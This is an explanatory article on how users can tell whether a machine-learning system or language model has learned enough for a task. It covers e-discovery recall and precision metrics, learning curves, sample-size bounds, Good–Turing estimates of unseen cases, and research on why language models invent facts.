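# Has an AI system learned enough for a task, and how can its users tell?

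## What does it mean for an AI system to have learned enough?

Machine learning is a way of making software from examples. A developer gathers cases that people have already judged, rather than writing a rule by hand such as "report every message that contains the word *kickback*". An algorithm then adjusts a large set of numbers until the software's outputs mostly agree with those judgements. The resulting software is called a learned system, or model, and the examples are its training data.

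Banks use learned systems to catch fraud in payments, hospitals use them to analyze scans, and lawyers and police use them to go through collections of documents too big for anyone to read. These users rarely know which examples the system learned from, but they need to know whether those examples were enough for their task. They can't tell from the fact that the system gives an answer, because it gives one for every case, including cases that resemble nothing in its training data.

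### Why a learned system always has an answer

Document search shows the mechanism in its simplest form. In the process Grossman and Cormack (2020) describe in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, a guide for litigators, a person labels some documents as relevant or not. The software breaks each document into features (words, phrases, bits of words), and an algorithm works out how well each feature separates the relevant documents from the rest. One of the two algorithms they rated most effective is logistic regression, a statistical method nearly a century old. It gives each feature a weight, adds up the weights of the features in a document, and converts the sum *s* into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)).

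In an invented example, every message starts with a score of −4.6, the word "offshore" adds 3.0 and "invoice" adds 2.1. A message with both words scores 0.5, which corresponds to a 62% probability of being relevant. A message with no words that change the score stays at −4.6, which corresponds to 1%. The user sets a threshold, the score above which the system reports a message as a hit.

A message in a slang that never occurred in the training data also stays at −4.6, because none of its words has a weight. The system therefore rates it 99% likely to be irrelevant. If the message is about a bribe, that rating is a confident error, a wrong output given with high confidence. If the system rates every message in that slang this way and the user doesn't suspect it, the slang is a blind spot.

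Neural networks, which stack many layers of weighted sums, have the same problem. *GIM* (2020) illustrates it with a network that had learned to tell three clusters of points apart. The network assigned points from a fourth cluster to one of the three with high confidence. It had learned the borders between the known clusters, and those borders divide the whole plane, including regions with no examples. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) shows more generally that in a very common family of networks, confidence can grow without limit as a case moves away from the training data. This depends partly on the network's design, since an older type, the RBF network, spreads its confidence almost evenly over the possible answers when a case is far from the data.

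Language models also guess when they don't know an answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for one author's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. Three attempts produced three different dates, all wrong. Part of the explanation is that most tests developers use to grade these models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a mistake or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right has a better expected score than "I don't know". *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that a penalty for mistakes changes this incentive. For example, if a wrong answer lost three points, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model's confidence was above 75%.

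### An example: 100,000 messages

An investigator has 100,000 messages, of which 1,000 are relevant to the inquiry. These messages are the target population, meaning all the cases on which the investigator will run the system. The relevant share, here 1%, is the prevalence, which lawyers call "richness". The system reports 5,000 messages as relevant, and 800 of them are.

| | Reported | Not reported | Total |
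|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Not relevant | 4,200 | 94,800 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,000 | 95,000 | 100,000 |

Suppose a system searches 100,000 messages, of which 1,000 are relevant, and reports 5,000, of which 800 are relevant. Recall is the share of relevant messages that the system reports, which is 800 of 1,000, or 80%. Precision is the share of reported messages that are relevant, which is 800 of 5,000, or 16%. Accuracy is the share of all messages that the system classifies correctly. It correctly reports 800 and correctly leaves out 94,800, so its accuracy is 95.6%. The 95,000 unreported messages are the excluded pool, which nobody would normally read. The elusion rate is the share of that pool that is relevant, which is 200 of 95,000, or about 0.2%.

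A vendor could truthfully advertise "95.6% accurate" and "0.2% elusion" even though the system misses one relevant message in five. Both figures look excellent because their denominators include a huge number of irrelevant messages, nearly all of which any search would leave out. The table compares the system's search with other searches of the same messages. The last row assumes that the investigator lowers the threshold until the system reports 20,000 messages, 950 of them relevant.

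| Search | Relevant found | Recall | Precision | Accuracy | Elusion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report nothing | 0 | 0% | none | 99.0% | 1.0% |
| Pick 5,000 at random | about 50 | 5% | 1% | 94.1% | 1.0% |
| The system | 800 | 80% | 16% | 95.6% | 0.2% |
| The system, lower threshold | 950 | 95% | 4.8% | 80.9% | 0.06% |

The top row, Grossman and Cormack's own illustration, rules out accuracy as a measure for this kind of work, because the search that finds nothing scores best and the most complete search scores worst. The elusion rate does improve as a search becomes more complete, but at 1% prevalence it ranges only from 1% for a useless search to zero for a perfect one, so every figure looks small. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) similarly warn in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* that, at the same prevalence, proof that the missed items make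 up no more than 0.5% of the whole collection guarantees a recall of only 50%. The remedy is to convert the rate back into a count, because 200 relevant messages in the pool, compared with 800 found, are hard to misread.

High precision does not show that a search was thorough. Grossman and Cormack describe a 1985 experiment by David Blair and M. E. Maron in which lawyers and paralegals searched documents about a train accident until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant ones. On average they had found 20%, although their precision was 79%. They used keyword searches without machine learning, but anyone who reads a system's hits and finds them good can make the same mistake of concluding that the search was thorough.

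### Enough for which use?

The system is well worth using if the investigator wants leads, such as names, accounts and places to look next. About one in six of the 5,000 messages it reports is relevant, compared with one in a hundred in the unsorted pile. Reading them all at one a minute takes about 83 hours. The 200 relevant messages it missed may well point to the same people as the 800 it found.

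Then suppose the investigator wants to close the file and state that nothing relevant remains. A single missed message can make that statement false, and the same system, with the same errors, has missed 200.

Lowering the threshold would recover 150 of the 200 but would require reading 15,000 more messages. That would take 250 hours, or 100 minutes for each additional find. Someone looking for leads would probably decide against it, but someone who must disclose every message that might clear a defendant might have no choice. There is no formula for choosing the threshold. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework from the US standards institute, notes that some failures do more harm than others and leaves the exact cut-off values to human judgement.

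In most searches, missing a relevant item is a much worse error than including an irrelevant one. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari note that an item missed at the search stage is lost to every later stage, while a superfluous one only adds review time. That holds as long as a person reads what the system reports. Grossman and Cormack also describe lawsuits in which a party, to save money, hands over whatever the software labels relevant without reading it. A false hit can then give the other side a confidential letter.

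The figures also describe only one target population. If another 100,000 messages included only 100 relevant ones, and the system flagged relevant and irrelevant messages at the same rates as before, it would find 80 and raise about 4,240 false alarms. Recall would still be 80%, but precision would drop from 16% to under 2%, even though the software was the same.

Recall counts every relevant message equally, but in real cases some matter more than others. Grossman and Cormack estimate that perhaps 70% or more of the relevant documents in a typical matter resemble one another and may be only marginally important, while a dissimilar minority can be very important. If the 200 missed messages are scattered at random, most of them closely resemble something in the 800 that were found, but if they are the slang messages, the investigator has missed the one conversation that mattered despite reaching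 80% recall.

### Three questions inside one

People who ask whether a system has learned enough may be asking whether more training would still help, whether it now makes few enough errors for the task, or whether anyone can show that it does. A system can have learned enough in one of these senses but not in another.

Grossman and Cormack use the word "stabilization" for the point at which further examples would not substantially improve a model. A model can reach this point and still not be good enough for its task. If the 200 lost messages are of the type "same place as last time", whose meaning depends on an earlier conversation, a system that weighs words individually may stay at 80% recall however many more examples the investigator labels. Conversely, a system that would still improve with more examples may already be good enough for finding leads.

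Whether the errors are few enough depends on the counts and costs above. Showing that they are is harder, because a real investigator doesn't know the total number of relevant messages, which the example simply set at 1,000. The investigator reads the 5,000 hits, finds 800 relevant ones, and so learns the precision. But the hits can't show whether those 800 are 80% of 1,000 relevant messages or 20% of 4,000. To estimate the total, somebody has to check the excluded messages, usually by reading a random sample of them.

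NIST, borrowing from an international standard, calls this step "validation", meaning objective evidence that a system meets the requirements of a specific intended use. The EU's AI Act uses the word differently, which causes confusion. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, the Act defines training data as data used to fit the system's adjustable numbers, "validation data" as data used to evaluate the trained system and tune its other settings, and testing data as data used for an independent evaluation before the system goes into use. "Tuning data" is a clearer name for the second group. The separation matters because choosing settings is also a kind of fitting. An investigator who tries twenty thresholds on 500 labelled messages and keeps the best one is partly choosing the one that happened to suit those messages. A held-out test avoids this by using labelled cases that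 played no part in training or tuning. For example, Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, trained a classifier on 2,000 labelled documents out of 45,004 and excluded from training the 1,000 documents that a subject expert had labelled for the test.

Even a clean test scores the system's outputs against human judgements, called reference labels, and competent people disagree about relevance more than outsiders expect. In the 45,004-document collection, the first-pass reviewers had rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered relevant, and the expert rejected 61% of those that the reviewers had accepted. Grossman and Cormack's earlier guide says that a second, equally competent team will usually accept at most about 70% of the documents that the first team labels relevant. So the investigator's 1,000 relevant messages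 reflect one person's judgement, and a colleague might confirm only 700 of them. If one system has a recall of 80% against one person's labels and another has 85% against someone else's, those figures do not show which system is better.

### A classifier for one job and a general language model

An investigator who trains a classifier has its training data in a folder. The investigator can search the folder for the slang and, if there is none, label fifty messages that use it and train the classifier again.

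A general language model has no such folder, at least none that its users can open. The investigator writes an instruction in ordinary words ("report messages that discuss payments to officials"), and the model applies what it learned from its training text. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for its model Claude Opus 5, puts the amount of text at more than 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and describes it in broad categories such as software code, mathematical data and prose in a variety of languages. It lists Breton among the languages with comparatively little material. Someone with a phone full of Breton text messages can tell from this that the model was trained on some Breton, but not whether any of it was informal, let alone criminal.

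Such breadth may well cover slang that 2,000 labelled messages would lack. But whether more training would help is now mostly a question for the developer. The user can still change the instructions, the supplied examples and sometimes the model's weights. The other two questions are unchanged, as are the four counts in the table, but users have to rely more on their own test. Published scores are a weak substitute for it. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies and found none that adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported.

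The threshold can also become cruder. Cormack and Grossman's classifier ranked the documents and let the user stop anywhere, but the generative tool in their comparison offered only two usable cut-offs, one strict and one liberal, with no principled way to choose between them. A classifier saved on the investigator's own disk also stays the same until somebody retrains it, whereas a model that runs on the developer's servers can change without notice. An 80% recall measured in March may not apply to the model running in June. *ARISMA* (2026), a set of guidelines for AI-assisted literature reviews, therefore ties repeat checks to events as well as to the calendar.

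## How can one tell whether more training examples would help?

An investigator who has labelled 2,000 messages and wonders whether to label 2,000 more can learn a lot by first training on fewer. The investigator trains the system on 500 of the messages, then on 1,000, then on all 2,000, and each time measures the error on the same held-out cases. A plot of that error against the number of training examples is a learning curve. (Programmers often use the same name for a plot of error against training time, which doesn't answer this question.)

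Any single set of 500 messages may be unusually good or bad, so it is safer to draw several sets at random and average the results. In their review *The Shape of Learning Curves*, Viering and Loog (2021) add that settings that suit a small training set may not suit a large one, so the developer should ideally choose them again at each size. When only 1% of messages are of the kind sought, the error rate can stay almost flat while the search gets much better, so the investigator should plot recall at a fixed number of reported messages instead.

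### Fitting a formula to the points

Many learning curves come close to this formula:

error(n) = a·n^(−b) + c

Here n is the number of training examples and c is the floor, the error that would remain however many examples were added. The term a·n^(−b) is the part of the error that more examples can still remove. Halving that part takes twice as many examples if b is 1 and four times as many if b is 0.5.

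Suppose the error is 20% with 500 examples, 14% with 1,000 and 11% with 2,000. The first doubling removed 6 points and the second removed 3. If each doubling removes half as much as the one before, the next will remove 1.5 points, leaving an error of 9.5% at 4,000 examples. All the doublings after 2,000 can together remove only 3 points, so the floor is 8%. In the formula, b is 1, c is 0.08 and a is 60, so the error is 0.08 + 60/n.

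A formula with three adjustable numbers can exactly match almost any three measurements along a falling curve, so the perfect fit here is not evidence for the formula. The table shows the results of fitting the formula again with the last measurement one point higher and one point lower.

| Error measured at 2,000 examples | Predicted error at 4,000 | Predicted floor |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.3% | 2% |
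| 11% | 9.5% | 8% |
| 12% | 11.3% | 11% |

A test on 1,000 held-out cases can easily be off by one point by chance. So the investigator can't tell from these three measurements whether the floor is 2% or 11%, but can roughly estimate how much the next 2,000 labels would help. More training-set sizes, more repeats and a larger test would all make the estimates more reliable. Viering and Loog also advise keeping some points of the curve out of the fit and checking whether the formula predicts them. *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (2026), an overview for medical researchers, describes the accuracy of such extrapolation from pilot data as variable.

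The power law may be the wrong formula. It often fits best in the studies that Viering and Loog review, but in one study of 121 datasets an exponential curve fitted best in 64 cases and the power law in only 13. In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) trained 24 kinds of learner on up to 265 datasets and found that about 14% of the curves had significant irregularities, such as error that rose with more data or dropped suddenly after a slow stretch. The share was 1.5% for decision trees and 5.3% for logistic regression, but 27.9% for a simple type of neural network.

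*Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) attributes the usual shape of the learning curve to how common each kind of case is. If a system masters each kind after one example, and there are 100 equally common kinds, fewer than 1% of new cases would be of an unfamiliar kind after 500 examples, and the error would fall exponentially. If instead a few kinds are very common and a great many are rare, some rare kinds always remain unseen, and the error follows a power law. Interest in rivers is uneven in this way. Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026) found in *The Chronicles of RiDiC* that 81 rivers, 0.2% of those with an English Wikipedia page, drew a third of all visits to English Wikipedia's river pages in 2024.

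### What a floor can mean

The measured error may stop falling because some of the labels are wrong. If the people who labelled the held-out cases got 5% of them wrong, even a perfect system would score an error of about 5%. The investigator can check by asking another person to label a sample without seeing the original labels. If the new labels differ from the originals about as often as the system's answers do, more examples are unlikely to lower the measured error much.

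More training examples may not help if the inputs lack the information the task needs. *Births are difficult to predict* (2026) used training samples of up to 3 million records from a population register, and births stayed hard to predict. Presumably much of what decides whether someone has a child isn't in a register. For a message like "same place as last time", including the rest of the conversation might help where more labeled messages won't.

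A model can also be too simple for the data. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) compared speech recognizers of different sizes. One with 1.7 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million stopped at around 860 hours. One with 87 million stayed close to the trend for longer. A developer who had tried only the smallest model would have concluded that 170 hours was enough.

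The remaining possibility, and the most dangerous one for an investigator, is that the training data contain no examples of some kinds of case. Whether the curve shows this depends on where the held-out cases come from. Suppose the training messages come from an old inquiry in which nobody used a certain slang, and the new inquiry is full of it. If the held-out cases come from the new inquiry, errors on the slang keep the curve from falling below a certain level. If they come from the old inquiry too, the curve falls and flattens at a low error even though the system will miss the slang in the new inquiry.

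A flat learning curve shows, at best, that more of the same data won't help. *SeaAlert* (2026), a project to classify maritime distress calls by severity, trained its system on synthetic calls. Its curves flattened after about half the training data, but the paper still warns that real-world use may need larger and more diverse data. The curves came from clean text of the same synthetic origin, so they could not show whether the system would work on a real crew's calls over a bad radio.

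### A guarantee in advance, and its conditions

Learning theory can sometimes give a sufficient number of examples before anyone has trained anything. Suppose a learner has a finite list H of possible rules and picks one that makes no mistakes on its n training examples. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen rule errs on at most a share ε of future cases, provided that

n ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

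where |H| is the number of rules on the list. The proof is short. A bad rule, one that errs on more than a share ε of cases, gets a random example right with probability below 1 − ε. It therefore survives n independent examples with probability below (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). The chance that any bad rule on the list survives is then at most |H|·e^(−εn). Lecture notes by Barik and Dey (2025) set this equal to or below δ and solve for n, which gives the formula.

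There are 2^20, or about a million, possible rules that consist of 20 yes-or-no choices, such as whether to count each of 20 words. For an error of at most 5% with 95% confidence, the formula gives (13.86 + 3.00)/0.05, or 338 examples. Doubling the number of rules adds only about 14 examples, but halving the permitted error doubles the number needed.

However, a 5% error is useless for the 100,000 messages, because a system that reported nothing would be wrong on only 1% of them. To be sure of finding about 80% of the relevant 1%, the investigator would need an error of at most 0.2%, which requires 8,430 examples according to the formula.

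The guarantee also requires that some rule on the list fit every training example and that future cases come from the same source as the training examples. Disagreement between labellers usually prevents a perfect fit, but there are versions of the bound for that case, with larger numbers. Someone who trains on office email and then searches private chats has no guarantee, whatever n is.

The formula is correct for neural networks but nearly useless. A small network with a million parameters of 32 bits each can take 2^32,000,000 forms, so the formula requires about 444 million examples to guarantee an error of at most 5%. Real learners often need far fewer. Viering and Loog explain that bounds of this type must hold for the worst possible distribution of cases, even one that changes with the number of training examples, while a real user faces one fixed distribution that may be much easier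 to learn. The measured curve is a better guide to whether more labelled examples will help.

### How often a language model met a fact

Users of a general language model can't draw its learning curve, because they can't retrain it on half of its text. Researchers can do something similar by comparing the model's accuracy on facts that appear often in the training text with its accuracy on facts that appear rarely.

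Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) studied an earlier generation of models in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. For each quiz question, they counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about the poet's birthplace. The largest version of BLOOM, an open model, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents and over 55% when there were around 10,000. Differences in question difficulty probably don't explain this, because people did best on the questions with few documents. The researchers also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on the questions that had originally had many documents, so the number of documents probably affected accuracy.

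The pattern persists in newer models. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the references were real, accurate and relevant. In 37 of the 38 models, scores rose with the amount of literature on a topic. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best performer, scored 0.90 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million scholarly works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. But those topics are at the two ends of the scale, and across all 24 topics this model's scores barely correlated with the size of the literature. The number of works is also only a proxy for the amount of training data, which nobody outside the companies can inspect.

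A model that gives a wrong answer about a rare fact may still have learned it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could complete 2,150 facts from Wikipedia when given the text leading up to each one, and whether they could answer ordinary questions about the same facts. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro could complete 95–98% of the facts, but without step-by-step reasoning they couldn't consistently answer questions about roughly a quarter to a third of them. Gemini 3 Pro had stored almost as many of the rarest facts as of the most popular (94.5% against 99.5%). But without reasoning first, it could answer questions about only 63% of the rare facts it had stored, compared with 85% of the popular ones. Reasoning raised the figure for rare facts by 20 percentage points.

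For these models and this kind of fact, then, asking differently may help more than further training. But Wikipedia is about the best-covered text in training data, so the result may not carry over to a trade's internal jargon. It is even less likely to carry over to the names and nicknames on a seized phone, which probably weren't in the training data at all, so the user has to supply the relevant documents. Kandpal and colleagues found that giving a model a relevant document made it depend less on what its training data had covered.

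Developers who have the training data can still overlook rare facts if they watch only the average loss. *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026) compared models trained with 16-bit and 4-bit arithmetic. By the end of training on synthetic text, the 4-bit models scored 11 to 12 percentage points lower on facts that had appeared two to four times, but were within one point on facts that had appeared 32 times or more. In a second experiment, on natural text, the validation set contained none of the rare facts, so the standard loss curve could not directly measure how much worse the 4-bit models did on them.

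### How many examples from the user's own field?

A user who starts from a pretrained model and tunes it may need few examples. In *How many samples to label for an application given a foundation model?*, Nechaev, Przhezdzetskaia and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on top of four image models to recognize 21 findings in chest X-rays. They fitted learning curves to runs with at most 50 positive examples, then forecast how many each classifier would need to rank a random X-ray with the finding above a random normal one 90% of the time. They conclude that 50 to 100 positive examples are often enough both to predict eventual performance and to achieve competitive performance.

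The choice of starting model could change the forecast greatly. For pulmonary fibrosis, the forecast was 8 positive examples with the best X-ray model and 2,545 with a network pretrained on everyday photographs, but for collarbone fractures it was more than 100,000 with every model. Such forecasts deserve some suspicion, partly because the fit assumed that every curve would eventually reach at least 0.8. For collapsed lung tissue, the forecast with one model was 67 examples, but training on all the available examples brought that model only to 0.81, so the forecast was too low unless fewer than 67 were available.

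Language models show a similar spread. In *SFT-TA* (2025), which tuned models to find themes in text, most of the gain came between 100 and 300 labelled examples, and larger sets mainly made the results steadier from run to run. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) found that Llama 3 models did best after tuning on 240 examples and often got significantly worse with more.

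A specialized formal task needed more training examples. *Specification-Guided Synthesis of Deadlock-Free Communication Protocol Refinements with Large Language Models* (2026) reports large gains from 602 training pairs and saturation at around 9,500. But the researchers tried only 602, 9,500 and 10,800 pairs, so the gains could have ended anywhere between 602 and 9,500. The final 14% increase in training pairs is also too small to rule out slow further progress.

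People may also have to label far more examples than these counts include. The X-ray researchers could pick their positive examples from an archive that was already labelled. But if only 1% of messages are relevant, an investigator who needs 50 relevant ones has to read about 5,000 chosen at random.

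## How can one estimate what a system has never seen?

An investigator with a folder of 2,000 labelled messages can estimate from those messages alone how much of the wider collection the folder fails to represent. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces the method to Alan Turing and Irving Good's work in the 1940s at Bletchley Park, Britain's codebreaking centre. Biologists now use it to work out how many more genomes they must sequence to account for a given share of genetic variation.

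### Counting the kinds seen only once

Suppose the investigator sorts the 2,000 messages into kinds, such as invoice queries or lunch arrangements, then removes one message and looks for another of its kind among the remaining 1,999. The removed message would have been new to anyone who knew just the others if and only if it is the only one of its kind.

Repeat this for every message. If 60 kinds occur just once, 60 of the 2,000 messages turn out to be new, or 3%. The next message from the same source is in almost the same position as the one taken out, except that there are 2,000 known messages to compare it with instead of 1,999. So

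chance that the next case is of an unseen kind ≈ N1/n

where N1 is the number of kinds seen exactly once among n examples. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate, and they call the true chance the missing mass.

The one-message difference makes the estimate slightly too high on average, but never by more than 1/n, which is 0.05 percentage points here. Random variation in which messages are drawn causes larger errors. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the estimate's worst-case mean squared error between 0.608/n and 0.617/n. With 2,000 messages, the typical error is therefore at most about 1.8 percentage points.

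In a collection of 100,000 messages, 3% is about 3,000 messages of unfamiliar kinds. That figure covers all messages, but the investigator cares about the relevant ones. If 1% of messages are relevant, a random sample of 2,000 includes only about 20 relevant ones. If 8 of those 20 are the only ones of their kind, then by the same formula about 40% of relevant messages are of unfamiliar kinds. With so few examples, the estimate could easily be off by 18 points, but even 22% would be a problem.

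Neither figure is an error rate. A system may recognize a new kind of message because it resembles a familiar one, and it may fail on a kind it has seen once. The estimate also doesn't show which kinds are missing.

The estimate can be zero even when the sample has missed something. Suppose 10 of the 100,000 messages are in a slang. A random sample of 2,000 has an 82% chance (0.98^10) of including none of them, and if every other kind appears at least twice, the estimate is zero. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) warns against assigning zero probability to whatever the sample lacks. It adds that no estimator can reliably keep its error small relative to the missing mass without assumptions about how common the kinds are.

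The estimate also depends heavily on what counts as a kind. If two messages are the same kind only when they match word for word, nearly every message is one of a kind and the estimate approaches 100%. If all messages in the same language count as the same kind, the estimate is close to zero. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) needed a different definition for each of their two subjects in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*. They grouped materials by their chemical elements, so water and hydrogen peroxide counted as the same kind. DNA has no such natural grouping, so they counted a sequence of 200 bases as one of a kind if no other example overlapped with it on more than 150. For messages, a sensible rule is that two are the same kind if learning from one would help the system recognize the other. Applying that rule takes some guesswork, so it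 helps to make the estimate with both narrow and broad kinds and see how much it changes.

The estimate doesn't carry over to cases from another source, and neither does a learning curve tested only on old messages. It also fails if software chose which messages to label, as many document-review tools do, because the training folder is then not a random sample. The investigator can fix both problems with fairly little work by drawing 500 random messages from the new collection and counting those of a kind not found in the training folder. If there are 90, about 18% of the new collection is unfamiliar, and the investigator has 90 examples to label.

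### From unseen kinds to invented facts

The same count helps explain why language models invent facts. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) used it to prove that some pretrained models, which have so far only learned to predict text, must invent facts at or above a minimum rate.

Birthdays show how the argument works. Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in the training text concern a birthday that appears there only once. By the Good–Turing estimate, about 20% of the birthday statements in the wider body of text concern birthdays that the training text lacks. A model that imitates this wider text well will also produce unfamiliar birthdays about 20% of the time. But it has no means of telling which date belongs to which person, and everyone has 364 wrong dates for one right one. So nearly all of that 20% will be false. In general,

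rate of invention ≥ N1/n − miscalibration − small terms

Miscalibration measures how much the model's probabilities differ from the frequencies in real text. In a calibrated model, the statements it produces with a given probability have that same average frequency in real text.

The proof assumes that each document contains at most one such fact, that the training text contains no falsehoods and that there are far more false statements than true ones. In its simplest form, it also assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This last assumption is reasonable for birthdays but wrong for arithmetic, where a model can learn the rule and apply it to sums it has never seen.

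Kalai and colleagues later extended the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". Their version gives the small terms explicitly. For birthdays, they are 2/364 and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With a million examples, these terms are large enough to reduce the guaranteed minimum for a perfectly calibrated model from 20% to under 8%. With 100 million, they reduce it only to about 18%.

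Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on very simple models that choose each item based on the one before. They trained each model on 10,000 film records listing actors, title, director, genre and year. As the share of records seen only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of invented records rose from about 0% to about 50%. The share of invented records stayed below the share of one-off records because miscalibration also rose. They then deliberately made models overconfident by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples, which cut invention by up to 40% without loss of accuracy. Across the tests on simple models and larger language models, the reduction was significant in six of eight set-ups.

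Some miscalibration can therefore help, but Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that giving up calibration is not enough. A model that produces statements absent from its training data, and has no way to distinguish the true ones from the false, will very probably produce some false ones. More data alone doesn't prevent this as long as the model keeps producing such statements.

A good chemist's guess is far better than a random formula, so in science it is too pessimistic to assume that a model can't tell likely from unlikely among unseen statements. Uzunoglu and colleagues therefore allow for a "frontier" of plausible candidates. If a third of a model's guesses there are true, it makes one discovery for every two inventions, or false guesses. They trained two open models on sets of materials in which the share of one-off examples ranged from 0% to 100%. As this share rose,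 the models more often proposed the exact formula of a material added to a database after the training snapshot. In a separate test on unseen materials from the original snapshot, both discoveries and inventions increased. This suggests that rare examples are worth including in the training data, provided that somebody checks the model's guesses.

None of this gives an error rate for a finished product. Kalai and Vempala say their result does not make invention inevitable, because developers train models further after pretraining, which can reduce invention but make the models less well calibrated. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a system that has a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It never invents anything, but it lacks most of a language model's abilities.

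Finished products can also be made to answer less often. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, had four models answer 4,326 factual questions twice and withhold the answer if the two attempts disagreed. For Gemini 3 Pro, their scores imply that wrong answers fell from 28% to 9% of questions and correct ones from 71% to 61%. Withholding can remove a much larger share of correct answers. In a simulation in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), reducing errors from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the valid answers.

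The bound also does not explain some well-known errors. Models have often invented references to books and articles, yet most publications appear many times in training text, on publishers' pages, CVs and reading lists. Kalai and Vempala suspect that such errors come from limited capacity, since a model has to fit an enormous number of facts into its parameters. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) develops this explanation into a theory for a closed world, where the problem is limited storage rather than unseen facts.

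A user can't calculate N1/n for a commercial model's training text, but can often guess which facts would be rare in it. Many documents name a country's capital, but a person's date of death may appear only in one obituary, and a remark at a town meeting only in the minutes. If a model answers a question about one of these rarer facts without looking it up, the answer needs to be checked against a document.

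### Measuring distance from the training cases

Cases that differ by degree are awkward to sort into kinds. Chemists who predict a compound's toxicity from its structure, and geographers who map soil from a few hundred field sites, instead measure how far a new case is from the training data. They define an applicability domain, the range of cases close enough for the model's predictions to be usable. They withhold predictions for cases outside this domain, or leave those parts of the map blank.

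Suppose a geographer's soil model uses two inputs, temperature and yearly rainfall. The units differ, so the geographer divides each input by its spread among the training sites, say 5°C and 300 mm. A mountain valley is 10°C colder and 300 mm wetter than the most similar training site. After scaling, those differences are 2 and 1, so the distance is √(2² + 1²), or about 2.2. To set a limit, the geographer measures the distance from each training site to its nearest neighbour and finds that 95% of these distances are within 0.8. The valley is far beyond that limit, so the geographer leaves it blank on the map.

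This is closely related to counting kinds seen once. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) shows that the Good–Turing estimate carries over to distances. The share of training cases with no neighbour within a given distance estimates the chance that the next case will also have none. In the example that share is 5%, so about 5% of new sites from the same source should fall outside the limit. If 30% do, the new sites probably come from a different source, and the geographer can tell this before anyone takes a soil sample there.

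Field sites often come in clusters and messages in threads, so almost every case has a close neighbour in its own cluster or thread. This makes the limit too strict. Measuring the distance to the nearest case in a different cluster or thread avoids the problem.

An investigator can apply the same method to text. Software can convert each message into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that messages with similar meanings usually end up close together. When a search system withholds a prediction about an unfamiliar message, it should send that message to a person, because unreported messages end up in the excluded pool. If 5% of 100,000 messages are outside the limit, that person has 5,000 messages to read.

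Closeness to the training data doesn't guarantee a correct answer. The message "same place as last time" may resemble hundreds of harmless lunch arrangements in the training data and still be about a bribe. Distance also reflects only the features somebody chose to measure, so a distance based on counts of known words would miss unfamiliar slang.

Distance from the observed data does not guarantee an error either. Engineers often have to use simulations of physical systems for conditions that nobody has observed. In *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities*, Oliver, Terejanu and colleagues (2014) argue that this can be justified when a model rests on highly reliable theory, such as the conservation of energy, and its less reliable parts, fitted to data, stay within the range where somebody has calibrated and tested them. A message classifier does not rest on such a theory, and practically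 all of it is fitted to data, so the limit on fitted parts should apply to the whole system.

People who rent a general language model can use the word "tested" in that rule. They can't measure how far a message is from the training data, but they can measure how far it is from the labelled messages on which they tested the model. If a message is far from all of those, they have no evidence of how well the model handles it, whatever the developer's training data contained.

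### When the training data are secret

A few developers publish their training text. The Allen Institute for AI does so for its OLMo language models, and in 2025 it released a tool called OLMoTrace for searching it. OLMoTrace finds long sequences of words in an OLMo model's answer that also occur verbatim in the training text, and shows the documents that contain them. The search takes seconds, although the text runs to trillions of tokens. Someone who asks the model what a slang term means can see whether the answer repeats a dictionary page or a forum post.

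A match doesn't prove that the document caused the answer, since the same words may occur in many places. A missing match is even weaker evidence, because the model may have learned the same thing from text with different wording.

Investigators who use a closed model can estimate what it has seen by searching open training text for the vocabulary of their case. If a slang term occurs in 40,000 documents from the public web, a closed model trained on the public web was probably trained on that term too. If the term occurs in none, there is reason to doubt that the model has learned it, although the developer may have licensed other sources. For a live case, investigators should search their own copy of the text, because typing a suspect's nickname into a public website could leak it.

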